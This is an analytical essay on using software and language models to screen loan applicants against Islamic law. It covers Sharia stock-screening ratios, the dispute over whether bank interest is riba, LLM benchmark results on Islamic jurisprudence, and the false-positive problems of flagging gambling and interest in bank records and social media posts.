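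Malaysia's history shows how much discretion is involved. According to Securities Commission Malaysia's *Frequently Asked Questions On Revised Shariah Screening Methodology*, the regulator began screening in 1995 and added financial ratios only in a revision that took effect in 2013. It used to let companies earn up to 20% of their income from some activities, instead of 5%. According to a 2021 resolution on the use of sukuk proceeds, these activities included share trading, stockbroking and renting to forbidden businesses, so a landlord that earned 12% of its income from a nightclub tenant would have been within the limit. The council has since abolished the 20% allowance for listed companies, starting with financial years that end on or after 31 December 2025.

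In 2021 the council also let small unlisted companies have debt of up to 49% of assets, while listed companies had to stay under 33%, citing the limitations that small businesses face. This is a reasonable way to make policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the number measures how much riba is forbidden, since riba is equally forbidden to a small company.

### Purification

The tolerance lets an investor own the share, but not keep the forbidden part of the income. The investor has to give that part to charity, which is called purification. MSCI calculates what the investor may keep with a "dividend adjustment factor":

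(total income − (revenue from prohibited activities + interest income)) ÷ total income

Suppose a company has a total income of £200 million, including £4 million from pubs and £2 million in interest. The factor is 194 ÷ 200, or 0.97. An investor who receives a £100 dividend keeps £97 and gives away £3. FTSE Yasaar recommends a flat 5%, so the same investor would give away £5. The flat rate is simpler, and it should always be enough because a company with more than 5% forbidden income would have failed the screen.

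Index providers have also differed on which income counts toward the 5% limit. MSCI includes all interest income. Until September 2023, the Dow Jones test left out interest that was not part of a company's main operations, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Dow Jones Islamic Market Indices Compliance Criteria Update* (2023). A company with 4% of its income from alcohol and 2% from bank deposits would have failed MSCI's test and passed the Dow Jones test. MSCI's purification formula also applies only to dividends, so if a company pays none, the investor has nothing to purify under it, even if forbidden income has helped to raise the share price.

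### Applying the method to a person

A filter would screen Yusuf, the van buyer with the roulette photograph, much less carefully than companies are screened. The Malaysian council reviews each company every year using audited annual accounts, and The Star's *SC* (2025) reports that the regulator also makes enquiries with companies. The company data are imperfect, because MSCI relies partly on revenue estimates and Malaysia adds a judgement about a company's public image that no formula captures. But auditors have checked most of the figures, which no one does for Yusuf's photographs.

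A finance director can also look up the limits, calculate that the company is £2 million over, and repay £2 million of debt. Aslam and Aslam's abstract for SocialCredit+ gives applicants no comparable figure.

Company screens also tolerate a small proportion of forbidden income. If someone earns £30,000 a year and receives £60 in bank interest, about 0.2% of their income is forbidden. A company with that proportion would easily pass the income test, and its shareholders would give away 20p of every £100 in dividends. A filter on people could apply a similar tolerance by comparing interest or bets with income, if it had bank statements. It couldn't do this with a photograph from a casino, because the photograph doesn't show how much anyone staked.

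The 5% rule excuses a shareholder for what a company does, and a jurist could fairly object that it was never meant to excuse people for their own gambling. But the lender is not gambling, and is at least as far removed from a borrower's bets as a shareholder is from a company's interest income.

MSCI treats a company as non-compliant when there is too little information to judge it. This should not affect many listed companies, because they have to publish accounts. The same rule would be harsh in a lender's social media filter, where it would fail applicants who keep their profile private or have never had one.

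## Whose reading of religious law the system applies

Index providers disagree about how much interest a company may have. Screening people involves a more basic dispute among jurists over whether the interest on a savings account is riba at all. Whoever builds the filter has to take a side, even if they think they are only loading documents.

*"Interest" and the Paradox of Contemporary Islamic Law and Finance* (El-Gamal, 2003) sorts what Muslims today call Islamic law into five kinds: the codes of officially Islamic states such as Iran, the laws of other Muslim states, the rulings of international councils, the opinions of popular jurists, and those of the largely self-taught scholars on many banks' Sharia boards. The official kinds often contradict each other. Malaysian law, for example, let Islamic banks trade in debts, which jurists from the Arab world and Pakistan mostly rejected. A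 filter built on Malaysian law could therefore accept a debt trader that one built on a Pakistani scholar's opinions would exclude.

### The dispute over bank interest

Most jurists treat a saver as a lender. Suppose a woman puts £10,000 in a bank that pays 3% a year. The bank uses the money and guarantees to return it. In classical law, someone holding money for safekeeping may not use it, and must make good any loss if he does. Because the bank may use her money and owes her the same sum back, she has made it a loan, and her £300 of interest is riba.

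Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi disagreed, first in 1989 as mufti of Egypt and again in 2002 as head of al-Azhar, the Cairo mosque and university that has great authority among Sunni Muslims. His 2002 opinion answered a question from a bank's chairman, and al-Azhar's Islamic Research Academy supported it. In the English version published by Gulf News, savers appoint the bank as their agent to invest their money in its lawful dealings for a profit fixed in advance. The academy called this "halal and there is no ambiguity in it", because nothing in the Qur'an or the Sunna (Muhammad's example) forbids fixing the profit in advance.

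The opinion departs from the classical rules of mudaraba, a partnership in which one side provides the money and the other does the work. Under those rules, the investor must take a share of whatever profit is made. If the woman's share is 60% and her £10,000 earns £500, she gets £300, and if it earns nothing, she gets nothing. Under Tantawi's opinion, the bank may promise her the £300 from the start.

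Tantawi's reason for this was practical. An investor who is owed a share of the profit depends on the agent to report it honestly, and Tantawi thought the age too corrupt to rely on that. (The fixed payment in a Jewish heter iska addresses much the same problem.) He also drew on the earlier Egyptian jurist Abdul-Wahhab Khallaf, who argued that jurists had created the profit-sharing condition without any basis in scripture. Khallaf added that riba harms a borrower whose only fault is being in need, whereas here both sides gain. He also thought that even if breaking the condition spoiled the partnership, the person doing the work would become a hired worker and his part of the money would be lawful wages.

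As El-Gamal points out, the opinion avoids the word "interest" and deals only with what banks pay to savers, so it is narrower than the semi-official Egyptian press suggested when it announced that bank interest was now lawful. Tantawi accepted that interest on a loan is riba. To that extent, he agreed with an Egyptian mufti's 1907 ruling, included in Sailan Muslim's *Fatwas on Islamic Banking and Finance*, against fixed-interest business loans.

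The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which had condemned bank interest in 1985, answered in January 2003. It made four points:

1. Conventional banks may not put money into anything except interest-bearing loans and financial instruments, so the "lawful dealings" in the Egyptian opinion don't exist.
2. The saver is a lender, and the bank is not her agent.
3. Jurists have reached a consensus that all bank interest is riba.
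4. Even if the bank were her agent, she could only take a share of the actual profit, because a return has to come with risk.

The third point is a weak argument against people who dissent from the consensus. The first is much stronger, and El-Gamal calls it clearly valid. If lending at interest is forbidden, as Tantawi agreed, it is hard to see how an agent could earn the saver a lawful profit by doing it.

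Other critics objected to the relabelling. IslamOnline's *Understanding the Permissibility of Bank Interest* argues that a contract's effects decide its status, whatever the parties call the payment. That principle is risky for Islamic banks because murabaha closely resembles a loan. El-Gamal similarly argues that al-Azhar ignored what banks do with deposits, and that its opponents condemn interest while approving products that reproduce it.

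Both camps face outside pressures. El-Gamal notes that Tantawi issued his two opinions when the Egyptian government was worried about a shortage of savings. On the other side, Hegazy (2005), in *Fatwas and the Fate of Islamic Finance*, observes that relatively few Islamic-finance fatwas come from scholars without a post at an Islamic financial institution.

Tantawi's view is clearly a minority one. A Pakistani Sharia court dismissed it as "the solitary opinion of Dr. Tantawi of Egypt". But he kept to it, and in 2004 he told students that bank profits were lawful at fixed or variable rates, according to a press summary by Dialogue Across Borders. An interviewee in Asharq Al-Awsat defended fixed interest on bank investments for a different reason, arguing that money and banking had changed greatly since the 1970s, but conceded that clerics disagree.

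Naming an institution as the source of a rule isn't enough to identify the rule either, because the institution's position can change. A filter that follows al-Azhar, for example, has to specify the year of the ruling it applies. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani, who rejects the 2002 opinion, says that the same al-Azhar academy had earlier ruled bank interest forbidden.

### The exceptions that a simple rule leaves out

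"Flag any interest" is easy to program, but a jurist asked about a particular person would usually want to know more.

Jurists disagree about when necessity excuses interest. The Qur'an lets someone driven by hunger eat forbidden meat, and jurists derive from this a general maxim that necessity permits forbidden things, but only as far as the need requires. Ebussuud Efendi, the mufti of Istanbul from 1545 to 1574, used necessity to defend interest-taking, especially by religious foundations. Sultan Suleyman approved, but most Arab scholars did not. In 1999 the European Council for Fatwa and Research, a body of jurists serving Muslims in Europe, allowed families with no Islamic alternative to buy a home with an ordinary mortgage, though other jurists objected. A family in Leeds may therefore have taken out an interest-bearing mortgage after carefully following their scholars' advice, but their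 payments would look like anyone else's on a bank statement.

In a hadith, Muhammad says that deeds are judged by their intentions. Most jurists hold that a good motive does not make an interest-bearing contract lawful but does affect how blameworthy the person is, so someone who opens an account to receive wages is less blameworthy than someone who moves savings in search of the best rate.

Ignorance can be an excuse if the person could not easily have known better. Jurists usually give the example of a recent convert. A modern example might be a British worker whose employer enrolled her in a pension fund that holds bonds, and who has never looked at the fund's investments.

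The rule on repentance appears in the Qur'an's verses on riba. Whoever receives the warning and stops may keep what is past (2:275), and a lender who repents is entitled to the original sum (2:279). Suppose a man closed his savings account in March 2025 and has avoided interest ever since. A filter that reads two years of statements in December 2026 would still find the interest payments from early 2025 and count them against him, even though, on the plain sense of the verse, he has already put the matter right.

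The bank statement records none of these circumstances. A lender could ask about them, but somebody competent would have to judge the answers, so the decision would no longer be automatic. A jurist might also object to the search itself, since the Qur'an forbids believers to spy on one another (49:12), though it is debatable whether this covers public posts or bank statements the applicant handed over.

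### One applicant under the rival readings

Amina earns £28,800 a year after tax. Her employer pays it into an account that automatically adds interest, which came to £18 last year. She gave £18 in cash to a food bank. She now wants to buy a £6,000 car by murabaha.

On the majority view, the £18 was riba. Jurists who hold this view commonly advise people in her position to give the money to the poor without expecting a religious reward, because it was never properly theirs, and she has done that. They would probably also tell her to move to an account that pays no interest. Such accounts are available in Britain, so she could not easily plead necessity for keeping this one, and a strict scholar would conclude that she should have switched.

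Under the 2002 al-Azhar opinion, the £18 might be lawful profit. She could then have kept it, and her donation would be ordinary generosity. But the opinion concerned savings that people give a bank to invest for agreed periods. A salary account is for receiving wages and paying bills, so a careful follower of Tantawi might decide that the opinion doesn't cover it.

If she also paid £40 in overdraft interest, Tantawi's reasoning wouldn't cover it, because an overdraft is a loan. A filter built on his opinion would flag the £40 but not the £18 she received. A filter built on the majority view would flag both, unless it made an exception for money given away.

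That exception would be hard to program. The statement shows the interest but not what Amina did with the cash. Even if she had paid the food bank by card, the software would have to match the donation to the interest, and it could easily fail if she had rounded the gift up to £20. Without a match, she gets the same flag as someone who kept the money.

None of these readings prohibits the bank from selling her a car, and even the strict scholar has criticised only her choice of account.

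### What language models get wrong

A lender might hope to deal with all this by using a language model to read the sources and apply them to each person, as SocialCredit+ would to some extent. Researchers have begun to test how well these models answer questions about Islamic law.

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, tested nine models on 718 questions. An Islamic law expert drew the material from 38 legal texts written over about 1,200 years. The texts come from the four main Sunni schools, the small Zahiri school and two Shia schools. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers against reference answers. Two human experts independently marked a sample of 140, and the agreement was fairly good.

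The table gives the results when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65% | 21.25% | 17.65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63% | 19.18% | 7.84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79% | 27.53% | 7.84% |
| Grok-4 | 61.69% | 27.61% | 25.49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21% | 33.75% | 60.78% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.87% | 38.10% | 47.06% |
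| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78% | 31.72% | 41.18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72% | 59.21% | 86.27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96% | 57.44% | 72.55% |

GPT-5's headline score of 67.65% is an average over thirteen types of question, so a type with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counts equally, its score is 77%. But the 267 questions ask whether a named book discusses a named concept, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got nearly 98% of them right, presumably because the answer is almost always yes. Without those questions, GPT-5 got about 67% right.

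The "hallucinated" category is also broad, covering every wrong answer and any partly correct answer that contains invented details. In one of the team's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to list the conditions that Abu Hanifa, the founder of the Hanafi school, set for a salam sale, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The reference answer has six conditions. The model included two others, that the goods be available and that the parties name a place of delivery, and both counted as hallucinations. Although the model did not reproduce the reference list, it did not invent these requirements. Hanafi law requires the goods to be available from the contract until delivery, and Abu Hanifa required a named place of delivery for goods that are costly to carry.

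The scores by question type are probably more informative than the totals. GPT-5 got 78% right when it had to explain the reason behind a rule, but only 47% both when it had to list a rule's exact conditions and when it had to say whether an author cites another jurist and which one. This is a problem for a lender because the general explanation an applicant would read is likely to sound good, while the mistakes are more likely to be in the conditions that decide the case.

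Another 51 of the 718 questions contained a false premise. One treated a famous Hanafi work as Maliki and asked how it showed Maliki methods. According to the abstract, six of the nine models accepted such premises more than 40% of the time, but the results show five. All but six of these questions concern a book's author, school or date, so they mostly test whether a model will correct factual errors about books. The weakness could still matter in credit scoring, because a request to explain a mistaken flag also contains a false premise. An example is a flag against Yusuf for betting toy money at a charity evening.

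### A test built mostly on agreed rulings

In *SAHM*, Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) made a test closer to banking, with 14,380 items in Arabic. It includes questions on AAOIFI's standards, questions based on published fatwas, and ordinary accounting and business exams. They tested twenty models: GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, three Claude 4.5 models, Gemini 3 Flash, nine open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mixtral families, and four Arabic models (ALLaM, Fanar, SILMA and Jais).

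The best models did well on multiple-choice questions drawn from fatwas, with Claude Opus 4.5 getting 91.75% right and GPT-5 90.75%. On written answers about AAOIFI's standards, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 9.2 out of 10 and GPT-5 8.8, while none of the four Arabic models reached 5. A Gemini model marked these answers, which may have favored Gemini 3 Flash. When GPT-4o marked them instead, Gemini 3 Flash stayed ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but its lead on the standards shrank from 1.1 points to 0.2.

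Gemma 3 27B classified a permissible transaction as forbidden and misquoted a hadith in support. In a sample of 500 errors, about a quarter were wrong rulings and roughly 12% involved fabricated evidence.

The high scores don't show that a model can handle disputes, because the test contains few of them. Elbadry and colleagues report that 74% of the sampled questions concern rulings on which the schools agree, such as the prohibition of riba. They found significant disagreement in only 32 of 407 questions on riba and 6 of 64 on gambling. Where the schools disagree, any recognised position counts as correct. This is fair, but it means that a good score doesn't show which position a model would apply to an applicant.

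Agreement among schools is also the wrong measure for Amina's case. Tantawi and his critics disagreed as modern jurists about what a bank deposit is, not as Hanafis against Malikis, so someone who checks only the schools could think a question about savings interest is settled.

### Which school a model falls back on

*IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models favor one Sunni school by default. The 26 models, tested early in 2026, included some newer than those in IslamicLegalBench, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In 800 questions that named no school, each of the four options was the correct ruling of a different Sunni school. A model with no preference would choose each school about a quarter of the time.

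Gemini 3 Flash came close to that. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time, and the Arabic models chose the Hanafi one in 32–33% of cases. The researchers report that after correcting for multiple tests, only Claude Opus 4.5 showed a statistically significant preference. That is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5.1 figure, because chance would almost never produce a share as high as 35.6% over 800 questions. The models had to reply with a single letter. In a longer answer, a model might mention that the schools differ.

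The same test has 3,200 questions on Islamic law, each with one right answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered 89% correctly, GPT-5.2 86%, and the much older GPT-3.5-turbo 45%. Newer models are not always better, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73%, eight points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions cover prayer, family law and similar subjects but have no category for commercial contracts, so the scores are only indirect evidence about banking. Researchers are still adding harder tests, such as *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), which draws on 35 classical works and includes open-ended questions about a passage the model has to read.

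The strongest models at the end of 2026 are newer than those named here and would probably make fewer mistakes, but better recall would not settle Amina's case. Even if a model could recall every ruling on bank deposits, those rulings would include both Tantawi's and the Fiqh Academy's, and somebody would still have to choose which one it applies.

### Whether retrieval helps

When a model recalls a rule wrongly, the obvious remedy is to give it the text. A lender would most want to know how well this works, but none of these tests compares one model with and without AAOIFI's standards. The nearest evidence comes from Fanar, a Qatari family of Arabic models. Fanar-Sadiq, which retrieves Islamic texts, scored 94% on Abdelaal and colleagues' questions about the Qur'an, against 57% for plain Fanar. On Islamic law it scored 77%, against 75%. The two systems may differ in other ways, but the pattern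 makes sense, because retrieval helps much more with finding the wording of a verse than with working out what follows from a rule.

Inheritance law gives a more discouraging example. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 answered 93.4% of 1,000 inheritance questions correctly without retrieval, while a small Fanar model with Islamic retrieval got 48.1%. In one case, a man died leaving a son, his mother and his grandmother. The Fanar model answered that the mother inherits nothing and misquoted a verse in support. The Qur'an gives her a sixth. A larger model would probably have made better use of the same texts.

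Commercial tools for ordinary lawyers have a similar limit. Elmahjub and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two research tools that use retrieval, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's assistant, hallucinated in 17% and 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 alone. Retrieval from a fixed set of standards would very likely reduce invented rules. It would also make the choice of authority easier to see if the lender disclosed which standards it used.

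### How a single collection imposes one school

A developer may load a fatwa collection without realising that it represents one side of a dispute. Retrieval software selects passages without regard to how many jurists would accept them. Suppose a collection has 1,000 rulings on bank deposits, of which 950 call the interest riba and 50 follow Tantawi. If the software picks five rulings at random, there is a 77% chance that all five come from the majority. The model would then write a confident answer without mentioning the dispute. If the collection had no minority rulings, every answer would leave the dispute out.

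Two unrelated websites are called IslamQA. One mostly republishes answers by Hanafi scholars, and the other, supervised by a scholar based in Saudi Arabia, leans towards Hanbali positions. A developer who took rulings from the wrong site would apply a different school of law than intended, and the software would probably not detect the mistake.

The same thing can happen when a model is trained on fatwas. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on questions about worship in the four Sunni schools. In Elmahjub and colleagues' summary of the results, GPT-4o answered 56% of the Hanafi questions correctly but only 37% of the Maliki ones. They suspect that the Hanafi IslamQA was over-represented in GPT-4o's training data. They also warn that a dataset built from one fatwa source can create a "legal monoculture" that hides the other schools.

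Drawing on several websites helps only if they differ. Elbadry and colleagues took their fatwas from thirteen sites, eight of which they list as based in Saudi Arabia. One of the others is Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, which Tantawi headed in 1989. The team then removed greetings, links and many scholars' names from the text. They kept each source's web address in a separate field, so a developer could still trace a ruling, but a model trained only on the cleaned text may be unable to tell a Saudi opinion from an Egyptian one.

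Fatwas are also a poor basis for general rules. El-Gamal notes that a mufti gives each one for a particular time and set of circumstances, so a collection is unlikely to be consistent. A search about Amina, who has other options, could return a fatwa that excuses an interest-bearing account in a town without an Islamic bank. A stern reply to someone chasing high interest could also come up for a worker who never asked for any interest.

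Several religious authorities would not let software make this sort of judgement. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a very large Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to check what AI produces on religious matters. Malaysian scholars have proposed, more modestly, that an AI system should either name the tradition it follows or present answers from several. A lender could name the ruling it follows in one sentence, by telling Amina that it had flagged her £18 under the Fiqh Academy's 1985 resolution and that al-Azhar has ruled differently on savings.

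## How ordinary behaviour gets flagged: ambiguous evidence and false positives

Once a lender has settled on a ruling, its software still has to determine from bank records, posts and pictures whether the applicant did what the ruling forbids. A flag against someone who didn't is a false positive. If the £18 on Amina's statement had been a refund from a shoe shop, for example, knowing which ruling the lender applied would be little use to her.

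### Merchant category codes

A card payment carries a four-digit merchant category code for the type of business that took the money. Under Visa's *Merchant Data Standards Manual* (2025), the code normally reflects the merchant's largest source of sales, so a bookshop that also sells newspapers is coded as a bookshop. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5908208* notes that the code is chosen by the acquirer, the company that handles the merchant's card payments, and not by the merchant. The code for betting is 7995, and the simplest gambling filter checks for that number.

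Code 7995 also covers bingo, raffle tickets and sweepstakes. A merchant that takes bets online has to use it for everything it sells online, even if betting is a sideline. Read literally, this rule requires a hospice that sells raffle tickets on its website to code donations made there as betting too, and a filter would then count the donors as gamblers.

Card payment codes don't always separate gambling from lodging at casino hotels. Visa asks these hotels to code casino chips as betting, under 7995, and other sales separately, but a merchant that can't tell which transactions are betting has to code them all as 7995. A nurse who stayed at such a hotel for a conference could appear to have gambled the price of her room. Some casino hotels have their own code. According to PayAtlas' guide *3728 Bally's hotel and casino*, code 3728 covers both lodging and casino services. A filter that treats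 3728 as gambling would flag guests who paid only for a room, while one that treats it as lodging could miss guests who gambled.

The codes also miss a lot of gambling. State-owned lotteries outside the United States have a separate code, 9406, and some gambling sites deliberately use the wrong code. In a 2025 Financial Ombudsman Service decision, *DRN-5720607*, a man with a gambling addiction had asked his bank, Chase, to block gambling payments, but he was still able to pay about £1,750 to a gambling-linked website registered as a seller of digital goods. The ombudsman observed that merchants tend to do this so that customers can get round the blocks. A Monzo customer made a similar complaint to the Service in *DRN 5842427*.

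A lender could respond by widening the list of codes, as CU\*Answers, which supplies software to American credit unions, did when it began holding funds for small online gambling transactions. The company's *A Note from Cards and Payments* groups digital games and video arcades with betting. The holds were for a dollar or less, so a mistake tied up almost none of the customer's money. A lender that copied the grouping would flag a father for buying his son a video game.

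### Searching for names and words

Bank transfers generally have no merchant category code. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5910811*, a customer transferred gambling money to a payment company, and the ombudsman did not think Monzo's systems would have recognised it as gambling. For payments like these, software has to rely on the text beside the amount.

One way to identify gambling in bank transactions is to search for the names of gambling companies. For *Open banking data modelling of gambling spend thresholds*, Britain's Gambling Commission searched for 207 brands in the accounts of 4,000 people who had agreed to share them. It acknowledged that it might have missed some transactions.

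Searching payment references for ordinary words can produce false positives. *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (2023) counted an outgoing payment as gambling if its reference contained any of twenty terms. One was "mecca", after a British chain of bingo halls. A Muslim's payment to a travel agent for a pilgrimage, with the reference "Mecca April", would have been counted as gambling. The list also included "monopoly" and "bet\*". If the asterisk stands for any ending, "bet\*" would also match a payment to a friend called Beth. A few such mistakes may not matter much in a statistical study, but they would matter to the people misclassified if a lender used the same list.

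Solidate, a Finnish company that offers debt consolidation loans, also uses payment methods to identify gambling, though for financial rather than religious reasons. It treats recurrent payments through Trustly, Pluspay and Euteller as gambling because gambling sites often use these services. Trustly also handles payments for ordinary shops, so their regular customers could be wrongly flagged. *Gambling among indebted individuals* (Marionneau, Lahtinen and Nikkinen, 2023) reports that Solidate rejected 4,006 applications because of gambling, in data covering 23,231 people. The researchers could not tell how many gambling payments Solidate had missed, because it gave them only those it had already labelled as gambling.

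A filter cannot detect cash bets or scratch cards bought with groceries. A man who buys £20 of scratch cards at the supermarket every week would therefore pass a filter that flags a woman for a single £2 online raffle ticket.

Commercial labels may also define gambling differently from the lender. TotallyMoney's *Affordability insights*, a help page from a UK credit app, explains that the app's gambling label leaves out lotteries and sweepstakes, and that low levels of gambling don't usually concern lenders. Jurists generally count lottery tickets as maysir (prohibited gambling), so an Islamic lender that relied on this label would miss one of the most common ways of breaking the rule.

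### Interest, refunds and shared accounts

Interest on savings has no merchant category code because there is no merchant. The bank credits the account with a description such as "gross interest" or "int paid". A filter could search for "interest", but it would also flag a florist who pays to advertise on Pinterest unless it matched whole words only. Interest that people pay can be harder to find, since a monthly mortgage payment usually combines it with repayment of the loan.

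Prize bonds are hard to classify. Holders of Premium Bonds, the UK government's version, can always get their money back in full, and they enter a monthly prize draw instead of earning interest. Many jurists forbid such bonds, either as riba, because the prizes are funded by interest, or as maysir, because winning depends on chance. Others have allowed them. Software might label a £100 prize as savings income, gambling winnings or an ordinary transfer, and the lender's filter would treat each label differently.

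Refunds can look like winnings. Suppose a man deposits £50 with a bookmaker, then changes his mind and withdraws it without placing a bet. *Role of Gambling in Payback Failure in Consumer Credit*, which used Swedish loans from 2015 to 2018, would have recorded £50 of gambling expenditure and £50 of gambling income. A man who bet the £50, won and withdrew part of his winnings would have a very similar record. The Gambling Commission could not see wins and losses either, but it used deposits minus withdrawals, which would at least be zero for the man who changed his mind.

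The software may not identify which holder of a joint account made a payment. If a husband bets from an account he shares with his wife, his bets appear on the statement she gives the lender. The card number might identify him, but a label such as "gambling" describes only the payment.

### How accurate transaction labels are

If the applicant sends scanned statements, the software has to read them before it can label anything. Ng, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-BAAM*, developed a system for small-business loans in Malaysia that read account holders' names and addresses perfectly. Its text for the transaction tables was about 98% similar to the original, measured by how many characters would need correcting.

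Labelling is harder. In *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation*, Aluffi, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a model on artificial descriptions based on British manufacturers' records and tested it on real transactions it had not seen. It chose the right category 73% of the time, or 90% when it was confident. Personal accounts should be easier to label, because consumers tend to pay the same well-known companies, and a big bookmaker is easier to recognise than a small supplier of steel brackets.

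An overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between categories. *Scalable and Weakly Supervised Bank Transaction Classification* (2023) found that labels from Plaid, an American data company, were highly precise for telecoms bills but often wrong for rent. That result is old, but a lender should still ask for the error rate on gambling specifically.

Anyone using such a filter should check its precision, the share of flags that are correct, as well as its accuracy. In *Who is Gambling?* (2022), software for identifying gamblers' cryptocurrency addresses was 90% accurate, yet only 67% of the addresses it flagged belonged to gamblers. Accuracy also counts the non-gamblers correctly left unflagged, and there are usually many of them.

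### What a post or photograph can show

A bank record at least shows that money moved. A post might not correspond to anything the applicant did.

Screening software could link a football supporter's photograph to maysir (gambling, which Islamic law prohibits) because his team's shirt carries a betting company's logo. *Shirt sponsorship by gambling companies in the English and Scottish Premier Leagues* describes how betting companies have long been prominent sponsors of British football. English Premier League clubs agreed to remove these sponsors from the front of their shirts from the 2026–27 season, but old photographs are still online. Written text can also mislead image models. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found that their model CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a note saying "iPod" on it. Today's models are much harder to fool, but even a perfect reading of the shirt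 shows only which team he supports. A strict scholar might tell him not to wear the shirt without accusing him of gambling.

A current language model would almost certainly recognise "I'd bet my house the 8.15 is late again" as a joke. But "There goes the rent money, thanks Arsenal" could come from someone who lost a bet or from someone who has never placed one. His friends would know which, but a stranger couldn't tell from the words alone.

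A filter looking for people who earn interest could wrongly flag a student who posts an essay on why the Bank of England should raise interest rates. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models could tell when someone repeats a statement without endorsing it. They paired hateful or false statements with replies that repeated some of the wording in order to refute it. GPT-4 mistook the repeated wording for the replier's own view in 20% of the hate speech cases and 23% of the misinformation cases. When asked only whether a reply was itself hateful or misleading, it wrongly said yes in 9% and 10% of cases, respectively. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. GPT-4 is long outdated and the study did not cover gambling or interest, so these figures are best taken as evidence of the type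 of mistake, not of how common it is now.

The hardest case may be a man who writes, "Four hundred days since my last bet." A keyword filter would detect only the word "bet". The post is good evidence that he used to gamble, but it is also evidence that he has stopped, which would count in his favour under the Qur'anic rule about repentance.

Software designed to find people with gambling problems would not necessarily do better. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) compared three models that processed users' posts one at a time. The model that found the most people at risk raised more false alarms than the most cautious model did. A support service might reasonably accept that, because a false alarm would lead to an unnecessary offer of help. If a lender used the model, the same false alarm would count against the applicant.

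### Arabic dialects and mixed languages

Arabic speakers mostly write formal documents in Modern Standard Arabic but often post in dialects that differ considerably from it and from each other. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) assembled 24,051 short texts in the standard language and five dialects, and native speakers labelled each one safe or unsafe. The best classifier was MARBERTv2, a model trained on Arabic tweets and then on the team's own data. It was right 98% of the time in Modern Standard Arabic and 87% in Moroccan. The researchers suggest that Moroccan vocabulary is more distinct and that the training data had too little of it.

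Four small general-purpose language models, given only a few examples each, were right 81–84% of the time overall. Larger models are probably better, but they don't judge this material reliably either. When GPT-5.2 was used to judge whether chatbots' answers to dialect prompts were unsafe, it agreed with a human in 78% of 242 cases. The texts concerned harms such as fraud, bullying and self-harm, so the figures don't transfer directly to gambling or interest. The gap between dialects probably does, since a model that handles Moroccan vocabulary poorly will do so on any subject.

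Mixed-language posts add another problem because the same spelling can have different meanings. *Just Dork and Crawl* (2025) used nine keywords to look for Indonesian websites that hackers had filled with gambling adverts. They included "judi", which means gambling in Indonesian and is also an English woman's name, and "bandar", which can mean a bookmaker or a port. The paper found some of the nine prone to false positives but observed none from the slang terms "gacor", "maxwin" and "togel". Neither study measured errors on personal posts that switch language mid-sentence, as many bilingual people's posts do.

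### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a lender and 3% of them gamble. The lender's filter catches 90% of the gamblers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

There are 300 gamblers, and the filter flags 270 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,700 applicants, which is 485 people. Of the 755 people with flags, only 270 gamble, so the precision is 36%. The filter is still right about 95% of all applicants. (A filter that never flagged anyone would be right about 97%.)

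Even if the filter caught all 300 gamblers, its precision (the share of flagged people who are gamblers) would rise only to 38%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 74%.

The result depends heavily on how many applicants gamble, as the table shows for the same filter.

| Share who gamble | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
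| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 63% | 5,670 | 185 | 97% |

The last row is realistic for some populations. Ghaharian, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Across the Bettor-Verse*, found gambling transactions in the accounts of 650,502 of 1,030,788 users of a British credit-scoring service (63%), a higher rate than in official statistics. Murphy and Muggleton (2025), in *Scaling Up the Evidence*, note that the sample includes only people applying for credit ratings and leaves out cash gambling.

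Devout customers of an Islamic bank presumably gamble much less than that. If so, the filter would be least precise for the customers who keep the rule best. In a population where most people gamble, nearly all the flags would be correct. But the typical gambler in Ghaharian and colleagues' data deposited only about 0.5% of their income, so a correct flag would be little evidence of whether such a person could repay a loan.

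### Scanning two hundred posts

A very low error rate per post can still produce a lot of wrongly flagged people. Suppose the software wrongly flags one harmless post in a thousand, and an applicant has 200 harmless posts. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one post makes a mistake on another no more likely, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

So about 18% of people who have posted nothing forbidden would be flagged. Two hundred posts is not unusually many. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2022* (2025) describes a 2022 competition to detect gambling addiction, in which the 1,998 users not classed as addicted had written about a million posts, an average of 500 each. At 500 posts, 39% of people who have posted nothing forbidden would be flagged.

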